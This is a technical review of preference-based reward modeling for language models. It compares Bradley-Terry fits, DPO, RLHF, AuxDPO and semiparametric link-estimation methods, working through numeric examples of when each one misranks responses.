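Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the correct order to pick the best one, even if the spacing between their rewards is wrong. They call this property order consistency, and any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward has it. In the two-prompt example, choosing the response with the highest fitted reward gives the better response both times.

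One theoretical result is that, if the Bradley-Terry model is true, a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the true reward differences as comparisons accumulate. This requires that the reward vary smoothly with a numerical representation of the text and that few pairs have preference probabilities close to 0 or 1. A second result drops the logistic link and assumes only that annotators make fewer mistakes when the gap in reward is larger. Under that assumption, a reward model that agrees closely enough with the labels will also mostly agree with the true order.

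"Closely enough" here means agreement with more than 85% of the labels, and the theorem guarantees little until agreement is much higher. At 99.75% agreement, for example, it can guarantee the correct order on at most 80% of pairs, and only if annotators are correct about 99% of the time on almost every pair. The rate at which InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other suggests that even a perfect reward model would match at most about 84% of their labels. The theorem is therefore of little use for ordinary preference data, although the point about picking the best response does not depend on it.

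Sun and colleagues also ran more than 12,000 experiments, using six versions of the Gemma and Llama 3 models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Existing reward models labeled the data in place of human annotators, with added noise that made 5% to 38% of the labels wrong. Each newly trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses, and the original reward model scored the pick. An ordinary classifier, which predicts whether a response won without seeing its opponent, generally picked better responses than a Bradley-Terry model did, but Bradley-Terry was better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Training on comparisons between responses to different prompts also improved the picks, especially when the responses to any one prompt were similar in quality.

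These experiments show that the Bradley-Terry loss isn't necessary for choosing among samples. But they don't test a wrong link function, because the simulated noise was logistic, as Bradley-Terry assumes. Picking the best of 500 samples also depends only on the order of their reward scores, not on the spacing between them.

Training with a KL penalty depends on more than the order of the rewards, because the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). Kallus shows that, under a fixed KL budget, this policy stays the same if the developer adds a constant to every reward for a prompt or multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. Other changes that preserve the order of the rewards generally alter the policy. They affect it less as β falls, because the policy then comes closer to always choosing the top response. At β = 0.1, the policy trained on the fitted reward still gives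 the better response on the first prompt a probability of 92%, while the optimal policy gives it 99.995%.

This error can leave an accuracy score unchanged. Wills and colleagues assess DPO by whether the policy shifts probability toward the preferred response, relative to the reference policy. In the two-prompt example, the optimal policy and the policy trained on the fitted reward would both get a perfect score.

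A wrong link can also produce the wrong order when annotators compare only some of the pairs. Suppose four responses to one prompt have true rewards of 2 for A, 1.8 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D, and annotators follow the same link as before. They compare A with C, C with D, and B with D. A Bradley-Terry model fits all three probabilities exactly, with gaps of 0.24, 0.24 and 2.03. This places A 0.48 above D and B 2.03 above D, so the model wrongly ranks B above A. More data on these three pairs would not reveal the mistake.

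### Annotators who care by different amounts

When annotators have different rewards, the response with the lower average reward can also win most comparisons. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's for 70% of annotators and 4 lower for the other 30%, and each annotator chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model. The first group picks A 73.1% of the time and the second group picks it 1.8% of the time, so A wins 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018, or 51.7%, of comparisons. But A's average reward is 0.5 lower than B's, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5.

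A wins because the logistic curve flattens. The second group cares four times as much, but its choices are only about twice as far from an even split as the first group's, so the larger group outweighs it.

The fitted reward is 0.07 higher for A than for B. If the reference policy produces the two responses equally often, RLHF with β = 0.1 trains a policy that produces A 67% of the time. A policy trained on the true average reward would produce B more than 99% of the time. The error comes from treating the fitted reward as an average of what people value. No test of fit could detect it, because a Bradley-Terry model can match any single preference probability exactly.

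*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) identifies the step where DPO's derivation fails. The log-ratios of the policy that maximizes average reward depend on the average reward difference across users, which is −0.5 here. DPO would turn this into a preference probability of σ(−0.5), or 38%. But the labels follow the average of the users' choice probabilities, which is 51.7%. The average reward difference doesn't determine this probability, so fitting the labels doesn't recover that difference.

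A different population could produce the same data. If everyone valued A 0.07 more than B, A would also win 51.7% of comparisons, but it would then be the better response on average. No method can distinguish these populations using only anonymous comparisons of A and B.

### Hidden context and Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats differences between annotators as one case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Other examples are the labeling instructions, the day of the week and a passing error of judgment. The paper's motivating example is a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less, even though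 this information matters greatly to the students who need it.

A Bradley-Terry fit provably ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response wins against the others. The name comes from a voting rule in which candidates earn points for every rival they outrank. The proof assumes unlimited data, uniformly sampled pairs and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. It also adds a small penalty on large rewards, because unanimous labels could otherwise push the fitted rewards to infinity.

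The result follows from the slope of the loss. Without the penalty, the loss is lowest when every response satisfies

Σ_b σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = Σ_b P(a ≻ b)

where b runs over the other responses. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for response a, and the right side is the number it actually gets on average. A response with a higher fitted reward has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins.

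This order is correct if annotators share a reward function and an increasing link function maps reward differences to their choice probabilities, because a response with a higher reward is then more likely to beat any given opponent. The ranking in the four-response example was wrong because the pairs were chosen unevenly and the model also used the wrong link function; the error required both.

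When annotators have different preferences, the Borda winner can lose to another response head to head. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and they always choose according to their ranking. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%. A's average win rate is 60%, but B's is 70%, because B wins 40% of comparisons with A and all comparisons with C. The fitted model therefore gives B the highest reward and predicts that 58% of annotators prefer it to A. If the 60% care a great deal about getting A, A also has the highest average value.

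Without C in the data, A would have the higher reward. The ranking of two good responses can therefore depend on which poor responses the developer included. Annotators can also manipulate the ranking. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count gives the same order as average value when individual deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. The distribution must also meet a mild condition, which the normal distribution does. The deviations have different distributions when people agree about some responses and disagree sharply about others, as in the Pell Grant case. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context, even with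 unlimited data.

Their experiment uses HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged helpfulness for one half of the data and harmlessness for the other. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness data and 25.1% for a model trained on both. The combined model's training data did not show which instruction applied to each comparison, so its one score merged two conflicting standards.

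Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative estimates a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. One version divides the possible rewards into fixed levels and estimates the probability of each. Ranking responses by the average of this distribution gave a jailbreak rate of 32.1%, higher than the standard model's. Ranking them by its lowest percentile, which penalizes responses that some annotators might strongly dislike, reduced the rate to 13.4%. Accuracy on the helpfulness test was 66.2% with either ranking, slightly below the standard model's 68.2%. The improvement came from avoiding disputed responses. The tests measured reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

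The analogy with voting has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's argument that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast number of possible responses and changes as developers collect more data.

### How much average value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the outcome can be when users' preferences differ. In their model, each user has a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for every response y, and prefers y to y' with probability σ(γ(u(y) − u(y'))). A larger γ means more consistent choices. (The paper calls this parameter β, but this report uses β for the KL penalty.) The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is worst.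 A distortion of 2 means that the policy can have as little as half the best achievable average utility.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose γ is 4.6, so that a user choosing between the best and worst possible responses makes a mistake 1% of the time. Suppose also that 19% of users give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the other 81% give A 0 and every other response 0.1. Users then split about evenly on every pair of responses, so the comparisons don't distinguish A from the other responses. Yet A has an average utility of 0.19, while each of the others has 0.08. With many responses and one comparison per user, a method can find A only by luck.

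In the worst case, the loss factor in examples of this kind is

D(γ) = (γ/2) · (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ))

which is 2.34 at γ = 4.6. It equals the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and γ, so it measures how much the curve flattens. If the curve were a straight line, the factor would be 1, and win rates would reveal average utility.

Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning, which aims to find a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. In their setting, DPO is equivalent to RLHF.

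| Method | Worst-case distortion with no KL limit | Worst-case distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least D(γ), or about γ/2 for large γ | At least D(γ) |
| Nash learning | Exactly D(γ) | Exactly D(γ) |
| RLHF and DPO | More than D(γ), at least about γ for large γ, and at most D(γ)² | Grows at least exponentially with γ, and can be unlimited if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently |

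At γ = 4.6, Nash learning guarantees at least 43% of the best achievable average utility, and RLHF without a KL limit guarantees at least 18%. The Nash learning guarantee holds because its policy at least ties with the policy that has the highest average utility, and when two policies tie, one can have a lower average utility than the other by a factor of at most D(γ).

A KL limit makes RLHF's worst case much worse because it can force a choice between two responses that the data rarely compare directly. Again with γ = 4.6, suppose 96% of users give C a utility of 1, A a utility of 0.22 and B a utility of 0. The other 4% give B a utility of 1 and the rest 0. B then wins 4.9% of its comparisons with C, and A wins 4.6%. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the fitted reward is slightly higher for B than for A. But A would win 70% of direct comparisons with B, and its average utility is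 0.21 compared with B's 0.04.

This mistake would be harmless if the policy could produce C. But if the reference policy almost never produces C and splits its probability between A and B, a KL limit of log 2 allows the policy to move nearly all its probability to either A or B, but not much to C. RLHF moves it to B, which gives about a fifth of the average utility that A would have given.

The example depends on a mismatch between the responses in the comparisons and those the reference policy produces. The original DPO recipe avoids this mismatch by drawing both from the same policy. Gölz and colleagues don't resolve that case, and know only that RLHF's distortion can still be at least about γ when γ is large. All these figures are worst cases, so they don't predict the loss on ordinary data. A policy with a high average can also serve one group badly.

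The same analysis applies to Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The top-ranked model may not be the most useful to the average user. Gölz and colleagues add that the site compares new and highly ranked models more often than others, and that a Bradley-Terry ranking can depend on which models are compared with each other.

### What pairwise labels cannot identify

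Anonymous pairwise labels don't always let a developer solve these problems by finding the groups of annotators and fitting a reward to each. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In another population, everyone chooses at random. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so the labels can't distinguish them. If annotators instead saw all three responses and chose a favorite, nobody in the first population would choose B, while a third of the second would.

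In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for using ternary preferences, which are preferences over three responses at once. They criticize RLHF and DPO for often assuming that annotators have uniform preferences and for relying on binary comparisons. Gölz and colleagues describe an earlier version of this work as learning separate rewards for clusters of users, then optimizing for the worst-off cluster. This goal differs from maximizing average utility, so a developer who can identify the groups still has to decide how to weigh them.

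Forcing annotators to choose between two responses can make indifference look like disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether a split in the labels reflects lasting differences between people, judgments that a two-way choice can't express, or both. For example, 60% of annotators might prefer A and 40% prefer B, or 20% might prefer A while the other 80% see no difference and flip a coin. A gets 60% of the labels in both cases, but only the first population includes people who would object to A.

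According to the published abstract of *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, even minimal information about annotators can improve the trained policy, and full feedback from every type of user makes it possible to learn the policy with the highest average reward. Some datasets already contain part of this information. Each InstructGPT ranking, for example, records one person's preferences among several responses, but the Bradley-Terry loss scores each pair separately and doesn't use the fact that the pairs came from the same person.

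## Errors that remain when the Bradley-Terry model is true

DPO can train the wrong policy even when annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and a developer can collect unlimited comparisons, because its derivation assumes a policy that can represent any distribution over responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible responses of ten tokens. Even a network with a trillion parameters cannot set all their probabilities independently, and a more accurate model of human choice would not remove this limit.

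### DPO as a projection

Let R be the set of implicit rewards, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), of all the policies that a given network can represent. Gopalan and colleagues show that, with unlimited Bradley-Terry data, DPO chooses the member of R whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to those given by the true reward, r*. Closeness is measured by a sum of KL divergences over pairs of responses, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it. The same measure determines the closest Bradley-Terry model when people's preferences don't follow one. Here they do, and the error arises because DPO can choose only rewards in R.

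If R contains r*, up to a constant for each prompt, the sum reaches zero and DPO finds the policy that RLHF is meant to find. Otherwise, DPO projects r* onto R, which means it picks the closest reward that the network can express. The comparison counts determine which reward is closest.

### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and three responses, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The second response is the best. The policy has a single parameter θ:

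π_θ = ( e^θ, e^(−θ), 1 ) / ( 1 + e^θ + e^(−θ) )

Training starts at θ = 0, the uniform reference policy, which has an average reward of 2. The policy favors the first response when θ is positive and the second when it is negative.

Relative to the third response, the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, while the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. No value of θ makes these match, because the policy can place the first response above the third only by placing the second below the third. Fitting each comparison exactly would therefore require a different value of βθ: 1 for the 73% who prefer the first response to the third, −0.5 for the 73% who prefer the second to the first, and −2 for the 88% who prefer the second to the third.

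In the simulation, annotators compare the first and third responses 50 times and each of the other pairs 5 times. The DPO loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

50 ( σ(βθ) − 0.73 ) + 10 ( σ(2βθ) − 0.27 ) + 5 ( σ(βθ) − 0.12 ) = 0

The middle term has a weight of 10 because the implicit gap between the first and second responses changes twice as fast as θ. The solution is βθ ≈ 0.40.

| Comparison | True share | Share that DPO's implicit reward predicts |
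|---|---|---|
| First preferred to third | 73% | 60% |
| First preferred to second | 27% | 69% |
| Second preferred to third | 88% | 40% |

With β = 1, the trained policy gives the three responses probabilities of 47%, 21% and 32%. The best response has become the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.90. Only the ratio of the counts matters, so 50 million and 5 million comparisons would give the same result. A different β wouldn't prevent the loss, since any positive θ gives an average reward below 2. The reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so missing coverage doesn't cause the loss.

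The reversal requires uneven counts, however. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction only when annotators compare the first and third responses more than about 3.65 times as often as either of those pairs. With equal counts for all three pairs, DPO gives the best response a probability of 48%. The original DPO recipe draws both responses from the reference policy, which would make the three pairs equally common here and avoid the reversal.

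DPO can fail even with equal counts. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with effectively the same one-parameter policy. The first two responses have equal rewards, and the third has a lower one. A positive θ improves the prediction for the first response against the third but worsens the one for the second against the third by more. DPO therefore stays at the uniform policy, whatever the size of the reward gap. If the rewards are 1, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, the RLHF policy puts nearly all its probability on one of the two good responses and has an average reward close to 1, compared with 0.67 for DPO. Gopalan and colleagues call this example degenerate because of its symmetry. Their own example shows that DPO can do worse than not training at all.

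### What two-stage RLHF does differently

Two-stage RLHF fits the reward separately from the policy. If the reward model is flexible enough, it learns the gaps between the rewards 2, 3 and 1 exactly, whichever pairs are common. The second stage searches for the best policy the network can express. That policy can't have a lower average reward than the reference policy, because the network can also express the reference policy, which has a KL penalty of zero.

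To compare the two methods, Gopalan and colleagues study small movements away from the reference policy, which is where a large β keeps the trained policy. They approximate the expected reward by a linear function of the parameters and the KL penalty by a quadratic one. The RLHF solution is then

θ* = θ₀ + (1/β) F⁻¹ A r*

where θ₀ stands for the reference policy's parameters, A r* is the gradient of the expected reward at θ₀, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the policy's distribution changes with its parameters. (If F has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) In the three-response example, the gradient is (r₁ − r₂)/3 and F is 2/3, so θ* = (r₁ − r₂)/(2β) = −0.5/β.

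The third response's reward doesn't appear in this result. More generally, RLHF reaches the same policy, to this approximation, for any two rewards whose difference δ satisfies A δ = 0. DPO can't ignore such differences. In the example, it has to fit its one parameter to comparisons with the third response, even though they carry no information about which way θ should move.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' alternative, AuxDPO, adds an auxiliary variable δ(x, y) to the implicit reward of each response and requires that A δ = 0. In the example, this constraint gives the first two responses the same δ. Setting βθ = −0.5 and adding a δ of 1.5 to both gives implicit rewards of 1, 2 and 0, whose gaps match the true gaps exactly. Because the fit is perfect, the counts no longer affect it. The auxiliary variables are used only during training, and the trained policy has θ = −0.5/β, the same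 value as the local RLHF solution.

The bandit experiments, in which each decision is a single choice among fixed options, compare AuxDPO with DPO, IPO and DPOP. DPOP is a version of DPO that also encourages a high probability for the chosen response. The average rewards below use the original scale of 2, 3 and 1, on which the reference policy scores 2.

| Method | Counts of 50, 5 and 5 | Equal counts |
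|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.90 | 2.17 |
| IPO | 1.97 | 2.03 |
| DPOP | 1.97 | Not reported |
| AuxDPO | 2.20 | 2.20 |

AuxDPO gives the best response a probability of 51% in both cases, still short of what RLHF could achieve. The reported figures use β = 1, where the exact RLHF optimum in this policy class is θ ≈ −1.0, with an average reward of about 2.42. AuxDPO reaches only −0.5 because it relies on the local approximation. At β = 10, the two values of θ are close, at −0.050 and −0.053. The proof that AuxDPO recovers the RLHF solution requires a sufficiently large β, whereas Rafailov and colleagues' default for DPO is 0.1.

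For language models, AuxDPO stores two auxiliary variables for each comparison, one for the chosen response and one for the rejected response. Its loss is

−(1/n) Σ log σ( r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) + δ_w − δ_l ) + λ ‖ (1/2n) Σ ( δ_w ∇log π_ref(y_w|x) + δ_l ∇log π_ref(y_l|x) ) ‖²

where r̂ is the implicit reward, n is the number of comparisons in the dataset, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty stands in for the constraint A δ = 0. Without it, the auxiliary variables could explain every label by themselves and the policy would have nothing to learn.

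The constraint contains one equation per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters has far more equations than auxiliary variables. If the gradients are linearly independent, only δ = 0 satisfies every equation. Gopalan and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to one batch at a time and add a term that keeps the auxiliary variables away from zero. If the gradients are independent, a small change in the network's parameters can also produce any set of implicit rewards on the training responses, so the projection error would come from the many responses outside the training set. It is therefore uncertain how well the three-response example describes a large model.

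The language-model results are nevertheless consistently better than DPO's. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, either on UltraFeedback or on part of the benchmark used for testing. The benchmarks were RewardBench 2 and MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. When they measured how often the model gave the correct response a higher score than a wrong one, AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. IPO did better than AuxDPO for Llama 3.2 1B trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro. They also had Llama 3.1 8B answer the MMLU-Pro questions itself, with these accuracies:

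| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Further experiments trained only some of the network's layers, which makes the policy class smaller. AuxDPO's advantage was significant when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, as the theory would suggest. But these comparisons don't include two-stage RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO approaches the solution it was designed to reach. The theory also assumes Bradley-Terry labels, whereas UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's scores, so the auxiliary variables might help on UltraFeedback for another reason, such as absorbing mistaken labels. AuxDPO also used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs that trained the 8-billion-parameter model, compared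 with 29 GiB for DPO.

### When RLHF and DPO differ

RLHF has its own weakness, because its reward model can also be too small. Shi and colleagues compare the two methods with unlimited Bradley-Terry data and perfect optimization, measuring a policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model is too limited |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
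| Policy class is too limited | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

The example for the top-right cell reuses the three responses with rewards 1, 1 and 0, but limits the reward model instead of the policy. The reward model must give the third response the average of the other two scores. Its best fit gives all three the same score, so RLHF leaves the policy uniform. DPO, with an unrestricted policy, finds the optimum.

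When the policy class and the reward model are both too limited, RLHF and DPO give equally good policies if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy class. Online DPO, which collects comparisons of responses from the current policy, can beat both in that case. When only the policy class is too limited, though, online DPO doesn't always close the gap with RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its objective resemble RLHF's.

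Shi and colleagues argue that a policy usually needs more capacity than a reward model. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy writes one token at a time, so it must assign each token a value that reflects everything that could follow:

q*(token) = β log E exp( q*(next token)/β )

where the average is over the reference policy's next tokens and q* equals the reward at the last token. For example, a reward model might only need to check whether a proof is correct, while the policy needs to know which opening lines tend to lead to correct proofs. This combines the reward with the reference model's habits, and the result can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

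The same difference can make DPO need more data even if both classes contain the truth. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, a reward model can use this sparsity to achieve a squared error of order k log d / n, whereas DPO's is of order d/n. But the faster rate requires an estimator that restricts the number of features used, which is generally hard to compute. For an estimator that can be computed efficiently, they prove only an error bound of order √(k log d / n). They prove the lower bound on DPO's error for n of order d² or more, and at those sample sizes the efficient estimator's bound is no better than DPO's d/n rate.

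The experiments use GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and treat another model's scores as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when the first half of the policy's layers was frozen, and worse when only the last part of the reward model was trained. A separately trained reward model also predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when both were trained on small sets of 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. These results match the theory, but the models are small by current standards.

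Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, place the problem in the reference policy instead. They argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, which requires

log( π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) > −( r*(x, y_w) − r*(x, y_l) )/β

Suppose the reference policy favors the worse of two responses by 10 to 1, the better response's reward is higher by 1, and β = 1. The RLHF-optimal policy still favors the worse response, by 3.7 to 1. DPO with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels and an unrestricted policy reaches the same odds, because its loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap is 1. The condition therefore shows when the target shared by RLHF and DPO is unsatisfactory, but it doesn't establish that DPO misses that target. As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose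 Constrained Preference Optimization, which changes the target by adding constraints that favor the preferred response. Their analysis assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a policy class that nearly contains the solution, so it doesn't resolve the projection problem.

### The same example with an unknown link

Methods that estimate the link function from data still need a large enough policy class. Kallus assumes that the class contains the optimal policy (realizability), which ensures that his preference model is correct for some policy and link. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, no increasing link can fit the data, because most annotators prefer the second response to the first, which requires a negative θ, and most prefer the first to the third, which requires a positive one. With counts of 50, 5 and 5, the best joint fit of a policy and an increasing link still has a positive θ, so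 the policy favors the second-best response. A developer who drops the logistic link has to assume realizability separately or find a way to relax it.

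## Keeping the reward and estimating the link function from data

A developer may believe that annotators share a reward without believing that their choices follow a logistic curve. Kallus's semiparametric preference optimization (SPO), published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, estimates the curve's shape from the comparisons while training the policy. It keeps the rest of the RLHF setup, including the goal of earning a high reward without moving too far from the reference policy.

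### From a KL budget to a single index

SPO replaces the KL penalty with a budget κ, which limits the average divergence over prompts:

maximize over π:  E r(x, y),  subject to  E KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ≤ κ

Line 1, the best policy if it uses the whole budget, for some β* > 0:
π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β* )

Line 2, the reward difference between two responses, as in the derivation of DPO:
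r(x, y) − r(x, y') = β* t*(x, y, y'),  where  t*(x, y, y') = log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − log( π*(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x) )

Line 3, the preference probability under an unknown link Φ:
P(y ≻ y' | x) = Φ( β* t*(x, y, y') ) = Ψ*( t*(x, y, y') )

Line 4, the same equation if the network can express π* with some parameters θ*:
P(y ≻ y' | x) = Ψ*( t_θ*(x, y, y') )

In line 3, Ψ*(u) is shorthand for Φ(β*u). Since Φ is unknown, multiplying its input by the unknown number β* gives another unknown increasing function. Line 4 assumes realizability, which fails if the policy class is too small.

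Econometricians call line 4 a single-index model. The prompt and the two responses affect the preference probability only through one number, the index t. DPO uses the same index and fixes the link function at σ(βu). Kallus's derivation also covers other divergences, which replace the logarithm with a different increasing function.

Manski, Cosslett, Han, and Klein and Spady developed estimators for such models between 1975 and 1993. They studied yes-or-no choices without assuming a distribution for the random part of a person's decision. Their index was usually a weighted sum of a few variables, and they wanted to estimate the weights. A language model's index comes from a network with millions or billions of parameters, whose individual values are of no interest. Kallus therefore bounds the error of the policy.

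### What comparisons reveal about the reward

Suppose three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and annotators follow the earlier link in which reading order matters. Then 56% choose A over B, 56% choose B over C and 94% choose A over C. A developer who knows only that the link is strictly increasing can conclude that the reward gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, because both produce the same share. The gap between A and C is their sum, so a share of 94% corresponds to twice the gap that produces 56%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the 56% shares would predict 62% for A over C.

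Kallus's general argument also relies on this addition of gaps. If an increasing function m turns another policy's indexes into the true ones, both policies fit the data. Because indexes add up across any three responses, m(u + v) must then equal m(u) + m(v). The only increasing functions with this property multiply their input by a constant, so the two policies agree on the ratios between all gaps.

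Estimating the link function from data requires at least three possible responses to a prompt and comparisons that cover a wide enough range of reward gaps. If every prompt had only two possible responses, and the preferred one won 56% of comparisons on one prompt and 94% on another, we could tell that the second reward gap is larger, but not by how much.

The constant itself remains unknown. Doubling every gap and stretching the link to match leaves every choice probability the same. The KL budget settles the matter. After training, the developer considers the family of policies

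π_β,θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 − 1/β) π_θ(y|x)^(1/β)

and picks the β at which the average divergence equals κ. For example, take two prompts, each with two responses that the reference policy produces equally often. One trained policy has an index of 1 on the first prompt and 2 on the second, while another has 3 and 6. With an average budget of 0.22, the developer picks β = 1 for one policy and β = 3 for the other. Both then produce the better response 73% of the time on the first prompt and 88% of the time on the second.

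This calibration step uses prompts but no preference labels, and with m prompts it adds an error of order 1/√m, up to a logarithmic factor. The exact formula is impractical for a language model because it normalizes over all complete responses. Kallus instead mixes the two models' next-token scores, with weight 1 − 1/β on the reference model and 1/β on the trained one. This approximation ignores how each token affects the rest of the response, so it works best when the trained model stays close to the reference model.

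### PSPO: a link that can only rise

Write z = 1 if the annotator chose y and z = 0 if the annotator chose y'. Profiled SPO (PSPO), which builds on Cosslett's estimator, looks for the policy and increasing link that together make the labels most likely:

maximize over θ and increasing Ψ:  (1/n) Σ [ z_i log Ψ(t_i) + (1 − z_i) log(1 − Ψ(t_i)) ]

where t_i is the policy's index for comparison i. In practice, the algorithm alternates between the link and the policy:

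1. Compute the index of every comparison under the current policy and sort the comparisons by index.
2. Fit the best increasing link with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which averages neighboring values whenever they are out of order.
3. Hold this link fixed and take several gradient steps on the policy.
4. Return to step 1.

For instance, suppose the indexes are −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 3, and the labels in that order are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third labels are out of order, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, 0.5. The fitted link takes the values 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. A policy that swapped the indexes of the second and third comparisons would fit every label exactly.

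The best increasing fit depends only on the order of the indexes, so the objective usually stays the same after a tiny change in the policy and jumps when two comparisons swap places in that order. This behavior makes the objective hard to optimize with gradient steps. Kallus's implementation smooths the problem by interpolating between the fitted values and keeping them away from 0 and 1.

### OSPO: a link from nearby comparisons

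Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO), which is closer to Klein and Spady's method, estimates the link by kernel regression. The predicted probability at index u is a weighted average of the labels,

ĝ(u) = Σ_j K( (t_j − u)/b ) z_j / Σ_j K( (t_j − u)/b )

where K is a bell-shaped weight and b is the bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose b = 1 and three other comparisons have indexes of 0.5, 1.5 and 4, with labels of 0, 1 and 1. At u = 1, the first two have equal weight and the third has almost none, so the prediction is 0.50. OSPO puts this prediction into the log-likelihood in place of Ψ. It leaves each comparison out of its own prediction, since the label would otherwise help to predict itself.

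The bandwidth is proportional to the spread of the indexes, so doubling every index has no effect. The estimated link changes as the policy changes. The implementation treats the stored indexes of the other comparisons as constants and computes the gradient only through the index of the current comparison.

OSPO doesn't require the link function to be increasing, so a policy with every preference reversed, paired with a decreasing link, fits the labels as well as the right policy does. After training, the developer checks whether the index is positively correlated with the labels and reverses its sign if it isn't.

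Kallus also suggests a simpler variant that would fit an initial policy, estimate the link function once and then train with that link held fixed. The final stage would resemble DPO with a different link function. He leaves analysis of this variant to future work because PSPO, the natural choice for the initial policy, has no known rate of convergence.

### RSPO and PoP-DPO: pairs against pairs

Ranking SPO (RSPO) avoids estimating the link function. It builds on Han's observation that, if the link function is increasing, comparisons with a higher index should more often have the label 1. RSPO therefore maximizes the probability that a randomly drawn comparison with label 1 has a higher index than a randomly drawn one with label 0, which is known as the area under the curve (AUC).

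If swapping the two responses changes the preference probability from p to 1 − p, we can write every comparison with the chosen response first. The index of comparison i is then s_i, the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Swapping the responses gives label 0 and index −s_i. Ranking comparison i above the reversed comparison j therefore requires s_i > −s_j, or s_i + s_j > 0.

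A count of correctly ranked pairs has no useful gradient, so Kallus replaces it with the logistic loss. The result is pairs-of-pairs DPO (PoP-DPO), shown here beside the DPO loss with β = 1:

L_DPO = (1/n) Σ_i log( 1 + exp(−s_i) )

L_PoP-DPO = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j log( 1 + exp(−(s_i + s_j)) )

The table gives each term of both losses for three comparisons with margins of 2, 0.5 and −1. The negative margin means that the policy favors the rejected response in the last comparison.

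| | Margin 2 | Margin 0.5 | Margin −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.13 | 0.47 | 1.31 |
| PoP-DPO, paired with margin 2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| PoP-DPO, paired with margin 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
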